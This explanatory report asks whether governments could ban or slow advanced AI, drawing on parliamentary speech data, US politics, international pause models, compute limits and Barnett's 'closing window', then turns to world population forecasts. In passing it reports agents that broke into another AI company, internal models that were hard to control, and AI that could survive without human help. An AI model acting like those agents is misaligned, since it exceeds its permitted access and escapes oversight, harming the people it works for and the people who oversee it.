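Bills and lawsuits can give a misleading picture of what politicians want, because the unusual ones attract the most attention. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) instead examines ordinary debate, using 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The countries include the United States, Britain, Germany, India, Japan and Brazil, but not China.

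Chueri and Törnberg first searched the speeches for words connected with AI and automation, which left 19,411. An AI model then picked out 5,317 that connected the technology to work, and recorded whether each speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity and what the speaker wanted done. The model was not told the speaker's party, which made it less likely to guess a view from the party's reputation. On 538 speeches, the model and a human coder agreed 98 per cent of the time on whether a speech was about AI and work. They agreed less well on what speakers proposed, particularly in a second set of speeches chosen to be difficult, but well enough to trust differences as large as those in the table.

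| What speakers proposed | Examples | Share of proposals |
|---|---|---|
| **Enablement and investment** | Help for firms that adopt AI, public AI programmes, infrastructure | 55.2% |
| **Regulation and restriction** | Safeguards, a voice for workers, moratoriums, taxes on robots | 21.8% |
| **Training** | Reskilling, AI lessons in schools | 20.6% |
| **Compensation** | Unemployment insurance, shorter hours, basic income | 2.3% |

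Even the 21.8 per cent overstates support for blocking AI. Chueri and Törnberg sorted these proposals by topic, and the largest group, 36 per cent, concerned copyright, the media and creative work. Another 24 per cent were for regulation that would leave room for innovation. Safeguards against job loss made up 27 per cent, or about 6 per cent of all proposals, and many of those would fall well short of a ban.

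The parties disagree about whether AI is a problem. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view described AI as a threat to work. Among liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties, 80 to 86 per cent of such speeches described it as an opportunity, though some also mentioned a threat. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often, but on balance preferred to promote AI.

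The radical right's enthusiasm for AI makes a broad coalition against it less likely. In parliament, these parties talk about national competitiveness and the danger of falling behind, even though they have tended to do well among workers exposed to automation. Parties in government were also somewhat keener on AI than parties in opposition. This gives some reason to expect that critics of AI would become milder if they won power, though the study can't show that taking office changes politicians' minds.

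These findings are evidence against the claim that politics is already heading for a ban. They are also evidence against the main alternative, that governments will pay people to accept AI, because politicians hardly mention compensation. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that too few people may have lost out to AI so far to form a political constituency. Speeches about AI and work still made up well under 1 per cent of all speeches in 2026, so most parties have said little that would stop them from changing position if unemployment rose.

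The study may also understate support for restriction, for two reasons. It ended in April 2026, before New York's order and before OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company in July. And it covers only speeches that connect AI to work, so a politician who wanted to ban superintelligence because it might kill everyone would not count. In the United States, fear of catastrophe has produced a more drastic bill than fear of unemployment has. Sanders appeals to both fears, and in October 2025 he released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade.

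### Governments that want more AI

President Trump is the biggest obstacle to a national ban. In September 2026 he told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". He has so far encouraged companies to police themselves on safety, though the Associated Press reports that he has also expressed openness to more guardrails. Cappelletti notes that his resistance to oversight puts him at odds with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. He will find it harder to argue that rules would ruin AI companies if several of those companies ask for them.

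Supporters of AI have also tried to stop states from restricting it. In July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year block on state AI laws from a budget bill. Congress Docket's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025) describes a narrower House bill that would impose a moratorium on certain state laws that restrict AI. The bill went to a dozen committees in December 2025. That same month, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The Senate vote suggests that many politicians who wouldn't ban AI don't want to give up their states' right to restrict it.

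The industry has also prepared for elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict state regulation. Anthropic, however, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Europe regulates AI more strictly than the United States, but European leaders also want more AI. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported in November 2026 that the European Union plans seven large AI computing centres, costing about €30 billion. China is building its own, though it has fewer advanced chips. The research group Epoch AI estimated that month that one of China's largest AI data centres had only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. The chip shortage may slow Chinese developers,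 but the Chinese government did not choose it as a restriction on AI.

### Restraint by the developers

Companies can also limit AI by not releasing it. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had found these models, which were far more powerful than their public ones, hard to control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

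Withholding a model delays its deployment but not necessarily the development of new models. Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, but those models could still help build the next ones. Reason cites an estimate from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks came from using AI in its own research. A company that released nothing could still get closer to AGI if investors were willing to fund models that earned little. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

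A company that slows down alone risks losing customers to its rivals, so developers would find it easier to slow down together. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that some chief executives support slowing development so that safety measures can catch up. But an agreement between competitors to limit what they sell can break antitrust law. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a September suit that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI at the expense of paying subscribers. The November suit also targets all four and accuses them of refusing to stop. A law that applied to every developer would remove the need for an agreement between competitors, which may be one reason some executives prefer regulation.

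### What has slowed so far

The table counts a measure as having slowed something if it has stopped or delayed an identifiable project or service.

| Measure | Where it would act | Status in early December 2026 | Measurable slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act** | Development | Not passed | None |
| **Suit against five developers** | Development and deployment | No ruling reported | None |
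| **National data-centre moratorium** | Inputs to development and use | Not passed | None |
| **New York's order** | Inputs | In force until a state study ends | Yes, state permits for large data centres |
| **Local data-centre refusals** | Inputs | In force in many places | Yes, dozens of projects each quarter |
| **California's freeway bar** | Deployment | Imposed in November | Yes, driverless freeway trips |
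| **Laws that require a human** | Deployment | In force in some states | None shown |
| **Hollywood contracts of 2023** | Deployment | Three-year terms, open to renegotiation | None shown |
| **Developers withholding models** | Deployment | Voluntary | Possibly some releases |

Three of the nine restrictions have clearly slowed something, but none of the three was mainly an attempt to save jobs. People who oppose data centres often worry about electricity, water and noise, and California's concern was road safety. Workers who fear for their jobs may still benefit from these campaigns, unless the other opponents settle for cleaner power or safer cars. The Hollywood contracts and the laws that require a human have probably also kept some work in human hands, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

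There is no sign yet that any of the measures has slowed the development of AI models. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. They might have improved even faster without the fights over data centres, but delaying a data centre due to open in 2028 can't have held back a model trained in 2026. If local refusals limit AI development, the effect will appear later, when companies need the sites they failed to get.

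## Could a ban on advanced AI last and hold in every country?

A ban in one country would not stop developers elsewhere, so stopping AGI altogether would require a ban that covered every country able to build it and lasted as long as anyone wanted to build it. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) discuss whether regulation could do this, as one of nine possible reasons why AI might not cause explosive growth. They define explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30 per cent in a year.

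### Why the gains work against a ban

Erdil and Besiroglu take regulation seriously because of how companies build AI today. A model's performance depends mainly on its size and how much data it learns from, and increasing either takes more computing power. Large training runs need big data centres, which are hard to hide, so limits on runs above roughly 10²⁷ operations should be enforceable for some time. Governments could also ban unsupervised AI from courts and hospitals, or interpret copyright law so strictly that developers run short of data.

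But the gains from AI would give governments strong reasons to repeal such rules and companies strong reasons to evade them. Economies can't quickly produce more workers, but if AI could do the same jobs, they could add labour by building more computers. Erdil and Besiroglu think this could multiply output many times over and give a country an overwhelming military advantage. Enforcement would also get harder as training became cheaper. The human brain shows that human-level performance needs no more energy or data than one person uses. If the cost of training AI fell that far, enforcing a ban would take surveillance on a scale that no government has attempted.

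They therefore expect AI regulation to work about as well as nuclear arms control, which has been useful but hasn't stopped more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. They also describe England's attempt to keep its industrial technology to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, it prohibited skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and the government eventually repealed the laws. This is an imperfect precedent for a worldwide ban, because foreigners could see England growing rich from its machines, while no country would be openly profiting from AGI if every country gave it up.

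Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is "unlikely" to block explosive growth, which on their scale means a probability of 10 to 33 per cent. Their estimate is a considered guess, not the output of a model. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of their paper, adds that regulation could slow AI but probably won't halt it indefinitely.

Regulation is probably less likely to prevent AGI than to keep growth below 30 per cent a year, because a country could limit growth that much without banning AGI. Suppose the law reserved a share *f* of all tasks for people. In Erdil and Besiroglu's simplest model, automating the rest multiplies output by *f* to the power (1 − ρ)/ρ, where ρ is a negative number that measures how badly one task substitutes for another. With a quarter of tasks reserved and poor substitution (ρ = −2), output rises eightfold, partly because displaced workers move into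 the reserved tasks. Spread over twenty years, that is about 11 per cent a year, well below 30 per cent, even though AI would be doing three-quarters of the tasks.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) criticises the paper for overemphasising the number of workers and machines. It argues that technology and institutions, such as laws and property rights, determine how rich a country becomes in the long run. For example, when people move from poor countries to the United States, they immediately close at least 40 per cent of the wage gap with Americans, although their skills haven't changed. It also argues that present institutions could not support growth of 30 per cent, and that anyone who predicts it is implicitly predicting "massive property rights violations and a broader institutional regime change".

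This is a good reason to expect slower growth, since planning rules, licences and courts would delay AI without anyone voting for a ban. It is a weaker reason to expect that nobody will build AGI, and the article predicts an "intelligence explosion". But if institutions kept the gains small, a ban would be easier to maintain, because each country would give up less by obeying it. Erdil and Besiroglu also think regulation would face fewer obstacles if AI turned out to be worth less.

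### Why each country would be tempted to cheat

Two governments could both prefer a ban and still fail to keep one. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) illustrates this with a country that leads in AI and another that follows. In each cell below, the first number is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
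| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Gan assumes that each of two countries values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, and that they share control equally if both pause or both advance AI. The assumed chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, while advancing alone is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

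The follower does better by advancing whether the leader pauses (3.2 instead of 2.5) or advances (1.0 instead of 0.6). The leader faces the same choice, so both advance and get 1.0, although both would have preferred the joint pause. Gan chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from evidence.

Monitoring can make cheating less attractive. If the follower catches up in secret, its payoff is 3.2, but if the leader finds out in time and restarts its own programme, the follower gets only 1.0. Gan calculates that a 32 per cent chance of timely discovery is enough to make cheating no better than complying. At that rate, however, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, so a government that feared for its survival would want a higher chance of discovery.

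Fear of AI itself can also affect whether countries race to build it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two countries and assume that racing to superintelligence carries a 15 per cent risk of losing control of it, which would harm both. Suppose the two are equally capable and fairly sure that superintelligence is possible and that the winner will take everything. By the paper's formulas, both race if they think losing control would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely would be good. If they think it would be more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause.

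If the loser would keep 30 per cent of the value of winning, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A large gap between the countries creates a different problem, because the leader may feel safe enough to pause while the follower sees the pause as its only chance to overtake. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also links stability to fear, arguing that the more an agreement reduces the chance of catastrophe, the more security a country loses by leaving it.

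A ban is most likely to hold when both governments fear the same disaster, each can detect cheating by the other in time to respond, and there are few producers to watch. It is likely to fail if any of these conditions is missing, for example because many countries could build the technology. Roussel and colleagues expect a moratorium to be harder to sustain with more than two competitors.

### The United States and China

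The United States and China don't yet share enough fear of advanced AI to agree on a ban. In June 2026 the historian Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between them, and President Trump still treats superintelligence as a race to be won. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried, but much of their evidence for this dates from 2023 and 2024. It includes the summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, where 28 countries signed a declaration that raised concerns about catastrophic risks.

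The small number of chip producers makes a ban easier to maintain. A few factories make almost all of the most advanced AI chips (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*), and most AI chips are in American data centres. China has far fewer advanced chips, but it is becoming less dependent on foreign ones. In December 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek said that Huawei's chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*). Training a model is harder than running one, but any country with its own chip industry is harder to restrain from outside.

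Inspectors could find most large data centres, but they might miss chips that were smuggled or kept on military sites. Each government would have to open secret facilities to its rival. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust, so this isn't impossible, but Barnett doubts that today's leaders would agree to it.

Open-weight models are a further difficulty because anyone can download and run them, and no treaty could recall the copies already downloaded. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. This suggests that Chinese developers are closer to the leaders than the follower in Gan's example, which is six months behind, although the leading American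 companies have stronger models that they haven't released.

China's shortage of chips may matter more than how far it lags behind. In Gan's main example, the follower gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. This source shrinks as the follower catches up, so the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap after the leader halts. A follower that relies only on its own research but has as much computing power as the leader needs 4.4 months. An agreement would therefore be easier to keep while China is short of chips than if it began to make enough of its own.

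The two powers might persuade their allies to join a ban, but other countries could still refuse. Barnett notes that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing quickly. Whether those countries could build a dangerous system depends on how many chips it takes.

### A limit that catches less each year

Many proposals would prohibit training runs that use more than a fixed number of operations. Such a limit becomes less effective over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less computing power. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. To isolate the effect of computing power, they compared Llama models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods. They attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better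 methods, and estimated that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about six each year.

At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 4.6 × 10²³ in three years (10²⁶ ÷ 6³). A law prohibiting runs above 10²⁶ operations would still cover the largest runs, but a developer could then match today's result with less than half a per cent of the permitted amount.

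Training an equally capable AI would also become much cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. Combined with a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, this would reduce the cost of a $100 million training run to about $210,000 in three years. Almost any government and many universities and companies could afford that, so a ban that began with two countries and a few firms would soon have to cover far more countries and organizations.

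The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. After three years, a training run that originally needed 10²⁶ operations would still need 10²⁶ at the low end of that range, but only 8 × 10²⁰ at the high end. The highest estimates come from the Llama 3.1 models, which they trust less than the others. The rate may also differ between small and large training runs, but they didn't have enough data to check.

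Lawmakers could start with a lower limit for a margin of safety. If they set it a hundred times below what a dangerous system needs today, a sixfold annual gain in efficiency would use up the margin in about two years and seven months. A threefold gain, an older estimate, would take just over four years. But lower limits catch more harmless research and force inspectors to watch smaller groups of chips. They may also miss new techniques. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that training models to reason can add a lot of ability for relatively little computing power, so a model could stay well under a limit and still exceed the abilities the limit was meant to catch.

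The case for compute limits is that efficiency makes old results easier to reproduce, but the most advanced work still needs scarce chips. Companies usually use the savings from efficiency to build better models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. If AGI needs far more computing power than today's models, a limit could delay it for years. Researchers also need chips to test new methods, so restricting chips should slow efficiency gains too.

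Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the most advanced when they came out. A limit of 10²⁶ operations on single training runs would therefore already miss some of the best models. But Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so controlling the total supply of chips looks more promising than limiting the size of each run.

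### How governments could lose the option

Barnett's paper *The Closing Window* (August 2026) examines whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided to later. It describes fifteen developments that could make restraint harder or impossible, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he and his colleagues have drafted a treaty to halt the most dangerous AI development.

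| Could governments reverse it? | Development |
|---|---|
| **Yes** | Developers evade chip monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; states don't punish violations |
| **With difficulty** | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new ones; developers learn to train across many small sites; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI or support its development; power shifts between countries |
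| **Almost impossible** | Algorithms keep improving; someone finds a far more efficient method; someone builds or releases a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases AI that can survive without human help |

Most of the reversible developments are political, such as a government's decision about inspections. The almost irreversible ones are all technical, such as discoveries, which a government can't make researchers forget. If mass unemployment led voters to demand a ban, it might therefore no longer be enforceable by the time they did.

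Dependence on AI could stop people from demanding a ban at all. Barnett expects restraint to require more visible sacrifices as AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and daily life. Investors are already paying for data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving. People may come to value AI for medical discoveries or companionship, and AI companies are likely to lobby against limits. Barnett acknowledges that job losses could instead increase support for limits. So far, most Americans who often use AI still want more regulation.

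To address people's dependence on AI, Barnett proposes letting them keep the systems they already have and banning only the training of more dangerous ones. Such a ban would be much easier to pass because nobody would lose a tool they relied on. But employers could still replace workers with existing models, so a union that wanted to save jobs would also need limits on use.

A ban that leaves existing AI alone works only if existing AI is safe. Training an advanced model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and running it only a few. Once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to watch small groups of chips as well as large data centres. Ordering the developer to delete the model wouldn't solve the problem, because the best open models take up only about a terabyte and nobody knows how to prove to another country that no copies remain. Some Anthropic and OpenAI employees think their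 companies' strongest internal models are too dangerous to release. If they are right, it may already be getting too late for this easier kind of ban.

Barnett recommends steps that would keep a ban possible without imposing one. Governments would track AI chips and keep chip manufacturing in few places. Small buyers would rent computing power instead of owning chips. Governments would also fund ways to check how developers use chips, require companies to report what their models can do, and begin exchanging information with rivals. Barnett admits that nobody can tell in advance where the point of no return is, and concludes that governments should act early. The argument for acting early is stronger here than for many other feared technologies because most of these steps would be a small burden compared with a ban, and several would be useful even if no ban followed.

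In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) propose a treaty that would limit training, restrict research and subject both to international checks. They believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they acknowledge that the political will does not exist.

### How much time a ban could buy

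The estimates below concern different kinds of delay, and none is a forecast that governments will impose the ban in question.

| Kind of ban | Plausible delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **The leading country pauses alone** | About 12 months before its rival catches up | Gan's example |
| **Limits on computing power, with research unrestricted** | A few months | Barnett |
| **Two rivals pause and monitor each other** | About 11 to 32 months, or no agreement at all | Gan's example |
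| **The major powers agree to a verified slowdown** | About ten years | A proposal by the AI Futures Project |
| **One country limits AI in certain jobs** | Possibly decades | Past protection of local jobs; nobody has estimated it for AI |

A pause by one country mostly changes who builds advanced AI. Barnett's estimate of a few months is based on how fast algorithms improve, and he thinks governments would also have to restrict research to hold AI back for longer. A low limit with a wide safety margin might last a few years, as in the hundredfold example, but only if the sixfold rate didn't increase.

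The two-country pause in Gan's example breaks down because both sides keep adding chips while it lasts. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret, but after two years it would need only 5.7 months. The leader has less and less time to discover a violation, so monitoring has to become more intensive and expensive. After 18.9 months, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last 31.8 months, but if it cost twice as much, the two countries would never agree to one. A freeze on new chips and data centres in both countries would remove the main cause of the breakdown, though it would also make the pause more costly.

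The longest estimate of a delay comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Under its proposal, Plan A, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project calls this a recommendation, not a prediction. Larsen, a co-author, describes development over "maybe a decade or so" in Axios' *First look* (2026).

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that Plan A lets computing power grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the agreement collapsed, AI could improve much faster than if there had been no pause. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* defends the growth as useful while countries cooperate, but accepts that they would need to prepare for a breakdown. The objection is serious because a failed ban could leave the world with less time to adapt to AGI than no ban at all.

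## How far and how fast is the population likely to fall?

Even the ten-year slowdown that the AI Futures Project proposes would end well before the world's population starts to shrink. The central forecast in the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* is that the population will grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then slip to 10.2 billion by 2100. The Division still listed this edition as its latest in October 2026. In *Terra Incognita* (August 2026), the economists Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a peak of only about 9 billion, around 2056, if present trends continue.

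| | UN central forecast | *Terra Incognita* |
|---|---|---|
| **World fertility rate in 2026** | 2.23 | 2.19 at most |
| **Replacement rate** | 2.1 | About 2.2 |
| **When fertility falls below it** | Around 2050 | Probably 2026 |
| **Peak population** | 10.3 billion | About 9 billion |
| **Year of the peak** | Mid-2080s | Around 2056 |

Other forecasts differ just as widely. Researchers at the University of Washington expect the population to peak at about 9.5 billion in 2061 (The Week, 2024). The US Census Bureau forecasts 10.9 billion in 2100, which is higher than the UN's forecast (*Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective*, 2025). The UN's low-fertility scenario peaks at 8.95 billion in 2053. *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, a news report on *Terra Incognita*, notes that the paper's forecast is close to that scenario.

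### Why the forecasts disagree

The two forecasts are closer on present fertility than the table suggests. *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (IMF, 2025) gives the year the UN expects world fertility to fall below 2.1, but Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick use the higher worldwide replacement rate. In *The global fertility crisis is already here* (The Spectator), Fernández-Villaverde calculates that rate as 2.21 by dividing 2.08, the average number of births it takes to have one girl, by 0.94, the share of girls who survive to their reproductive years. *The world's birthrate may already be below replacement level* (Washington Examiner) reports that the UN expects world fertility to be 2.2 in 2030. With the same threshold, the two forecasts differ by only about four years on when fertility falls below replacement, and Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick accept that the data are too poor to settle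 the exact year.

Their lower estimate of present fertility comes from recent birth records. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that 37 countries recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 per cent. If these figures cover a single year, the 37 countries account for only about an eighth of the world's births, but subtracting 1.65 million from roughly 135 million births a year lowers world fertility from 2.23 to about 2.20, close to the paper's estimate.

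Most of the gap of 1.3 billion people comes from what each side expects to happen next, since a difference of a few hundredths of a child is too small to explain it. World fertility fell by 12 per cent in the ten years to 2023. If it kept falling at that rate, it would be about 1.7 in the early 2040s. The UN expects the fall to slow sharply and projects that world fertility will still be 1.8 in 2100, according to Global Issues' *Will Low Fertility Rates Return to the Replacement Level Any Time Soon?* (2025).

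Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a single-factor model to the fertility of 236 countries and territories from 1950 to 2023 to see whether the fall was slowing. The model splits each country's fertility into a part that moves with a factor common to all countries and a trend specific to that country. The common part peaked in 1978, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). The countries' own trends are now driving fertility down, with 219 of the 236 negative and none levelling off.

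This is good evidence that the fall had not slowed by 2023, but weaker evidence about 2056, because the model measures the trends without explaining them. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick looked at housing costs, women's education and other common explanations, and found that none fits a decline concentrated in poor and middle-income countries. They conjecture that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. Kearney and Levine's *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?* similarly concludes that short-term changes in income or prices can't account for the decline in rich countries, and that parenthood seems to have become a lower priority there. If so, an economic boom probably wouldn't reverse the decline, but nobody knows how far this change in priorities will go.

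Forecasts also differ on whether countries with very low fertility will recover. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) compares the UN's forecasts with those of a neural network trained on data up to 2023. In that year, 44 of the countries and territories in the comparison had fertility below 1.5. The UN expects nine of them to rise back above 1.5 by 2038. The neural network predicts a slight rise on average, but none of the 44 gets back above 1.5. It also predicts that 14 others will fall below that level, compared with seven in the UN's forecast.

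### How earlier forecasts turned out

The UN has a good record of forecasting total population a few decades ahead. Eleven of its twelve forecasts for the year 2000 were within 4 per cent of the true figure, according to the encyclopedia article *World Population Prospects*. Such forecasts are relatively easy because many of the people they count are already alive and errors for different countries partly cancel out.

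The UN's record on low fertility is worse. It predicted that South Korea would have 350,000 births in 2023, and Thompson reports that there were 230,000. The UN's 2024 edition put the chance that world population will peak this century at 80 per cent, up from around 30 per cent a decade earlier. According to *Dimensions of global population projections*, an article in *Nature* had already estimated that chance at 80 to 90 per cent in 2001. The scenarios up to 2300 that the UN published in 2004 all kept long-run fertility close to replacement. *Demographic Transitions Past and Present* (2026) notes that the UN's downward revisions have become large and that fertility has fallen further in many countries that were already below replacement ten years ago.

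These errors are a reason to expect the population to peak before the mid-2080s. But a peak of 9 billion would require fertility to fall quickly in Africa too. Women there still have 4.1 children on average, ranging from 1.2 in Mauritius to 6.0 in Chad, according to PRB's *Beyond the Headlines*. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick suspect that the UN overestimates births in some African countries, but incomplete birth registers make this hard to check. A peak in the 2060s, close to the University of Washington's forecast, seems a reasonable middle estimate.

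### Why ageing comes first

Because of population momentum, the world's fertility rate can fall below replacement in 2026 while its population keeps growing for another thirty years. Suppose a growing country has 40 old people, 70 middle-aged people and 100 young people. From now on, each generation has only 80 children for every 100 members. Every thirty years, the old die, everyone else moves up one group, and a new generation is born.

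| | Old | Middle-aged | Young | Total | Share who are old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Now** | 40 | 70 | 100 | 210 | 19% |
| **After 30 years** | 70 | 100 | 80 | 250 | 28% |
| **After 60 years** | 100 | 80 | 64 | 244 | 41% |
| **After 90 years** | 80 | 64 | 51 | 195 | 41% |

The population first grows by almost a fifth, because the large young generation replaces a smaller one as it ages. By the time the population has started to fall, the share of old people has more than doubled. After that, the population shrinks by a fifth every thirty years.

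The world is near the start of this process. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024) cites UN estimates that the number of births probably peaked in 2014. But the UN expects the number of women aged 15 to 49 to rise from nearly 2 billion to about 2.2 billion in the late 2050s. It attributes 79 per cent of population growth up to 2054, about 1.4 billion people, to today's youthful age structure. It forecasts that people aged 80 and over will outnumber infants by the mid-2030s, and that people aged 65 and over will outnumber children under 18 by the late 2070s, before the total population peaks.

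By 2024, the population had already peaked in 63 countries and areas, which hold 28 per cent of the world's people. These include China, Japan and most of Europe, so the workforce in some countries with large research and technology industries will shrink long before the world's does.

Ageing could go much further than it has in any country today. In 2019 Japan had about one person over 65 for every two of working age, the highest ratio in the world. Spears and colleagues calculate that if world fertility settled at 1.2, there would eventually be three older people for every two of working age. They assume that life expectancy rises to 100 and that people still stop working at 65, so later retirement would lower the ratio.

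### How fast a population halves

Once momentum has run out, the halving time depends on three numbers. Let *f* be the total fertility rate, *r* the replacement rate and *G* the length of a generation in years. Each generation is *f*/*r* times as large as the one before, so after *n* generations the population is (*f*/*r*)ⁿ times its original size. It has halved when (*f*/*r*)ⁿ = ½, which gives *n* = ln 2 / ln(*r*/*f*). Multiplying by the length of a generation gives the halving time in years:

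*H* = *G* ln 2 / ln(*r*/*f*)

If a generation lasts 30 years and replacement fertility is 2.1 children per woman, the population of a country with fertility of 1.48 halves in about 60 years. At 1.05, half of replacement, it halves every 30 years, and at 0.8 it halves in about 21.5 years. This calculation ignores age structure and changes in life expectancy, but its results are close to those of more detailed projections. For fertility of 1.2 it gives 37 years, while Spears and colleagues, who modelled each age group separately, found about 40. They also found that longer lives make little difference in the long run, because most of the extra years come after people have had their children.

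South Korea's fertility rate was 0.9 in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026). Singapore's was 0.87 in 2025, according to Aris. In 2024, the rate was 1.15 in Japan (health ministry) and about 1.6 in the United States (official statistics). India's was 1.9 in 2023 (Sample Registration System), and Nigeria's was 4.8 in the 2023–24 Demographic and Health Survey. China rarely publishes an official rate, but the UN's 2024 edition puts it at about 1.0. The table applies the formula to these rates.

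| Country | Fertility rate | Year | Long-run halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Singapore** | 0.87 | 2025 | 24 years |
| **South Korea** | 0.9 | 2026, third quarter | 25 years |
| **China** | About 1.0 | 2024 | 28 years |
| **Japan** | 1.15 | 2024 | 35 years |
| **United States** | About 1.6 | 2024 | 76 years |
| **India** | 1.9 | 2023 | About 210 years |
| **Nigeria** | 4.8 | 2023–24 | None, the population grows |

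These figures show how fast each population would eventually shrink if its fertility never changed and nobody moved in or out, so they are not forecasts. Halving times are especially sensitive to the assumptions in countries near replacement fertility. If India's replacement rate is 2.2, for example, its halving time is about 140 years, not 210. Very low fertility is no longer confined to rich countries. Thailand's rate in 2025 was the same as Singapore's, and Colombia's was 1.01.

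South Korea shows how much population momentum can slow a decline. If fertility stayed at 0.9 children per woman, its population would eventually shrink by about 2.8 per cent a year. But in September 2026 deaths exceeded births by only 4,705, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's births rise for 27th month in September* (2026). At that rate, its population of about 52 million would shrink by roughly 0.1 per cent a year.

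The world's population would take even longer to halve. If world fertility fell to 1.5 by the 2050s and stayed there, the population would eventually halve about every 62 years. But a rough count of births suggests that it would not fall to half its peak until around 2140.

### Could fertility recover?

South Korea is the most hopeful recent example of rising births. By September 2026, births had risen for 27 months in a row, and the fertility rate for that month was 0.95, up 0.10 from a year earlier. The statistics ministry attributes the rise to more marriages, more people in their thirties and warmer attitudes to having children. Having more people in their thirties raises births but not the fertility rate, so it can't explain the whole recovery.

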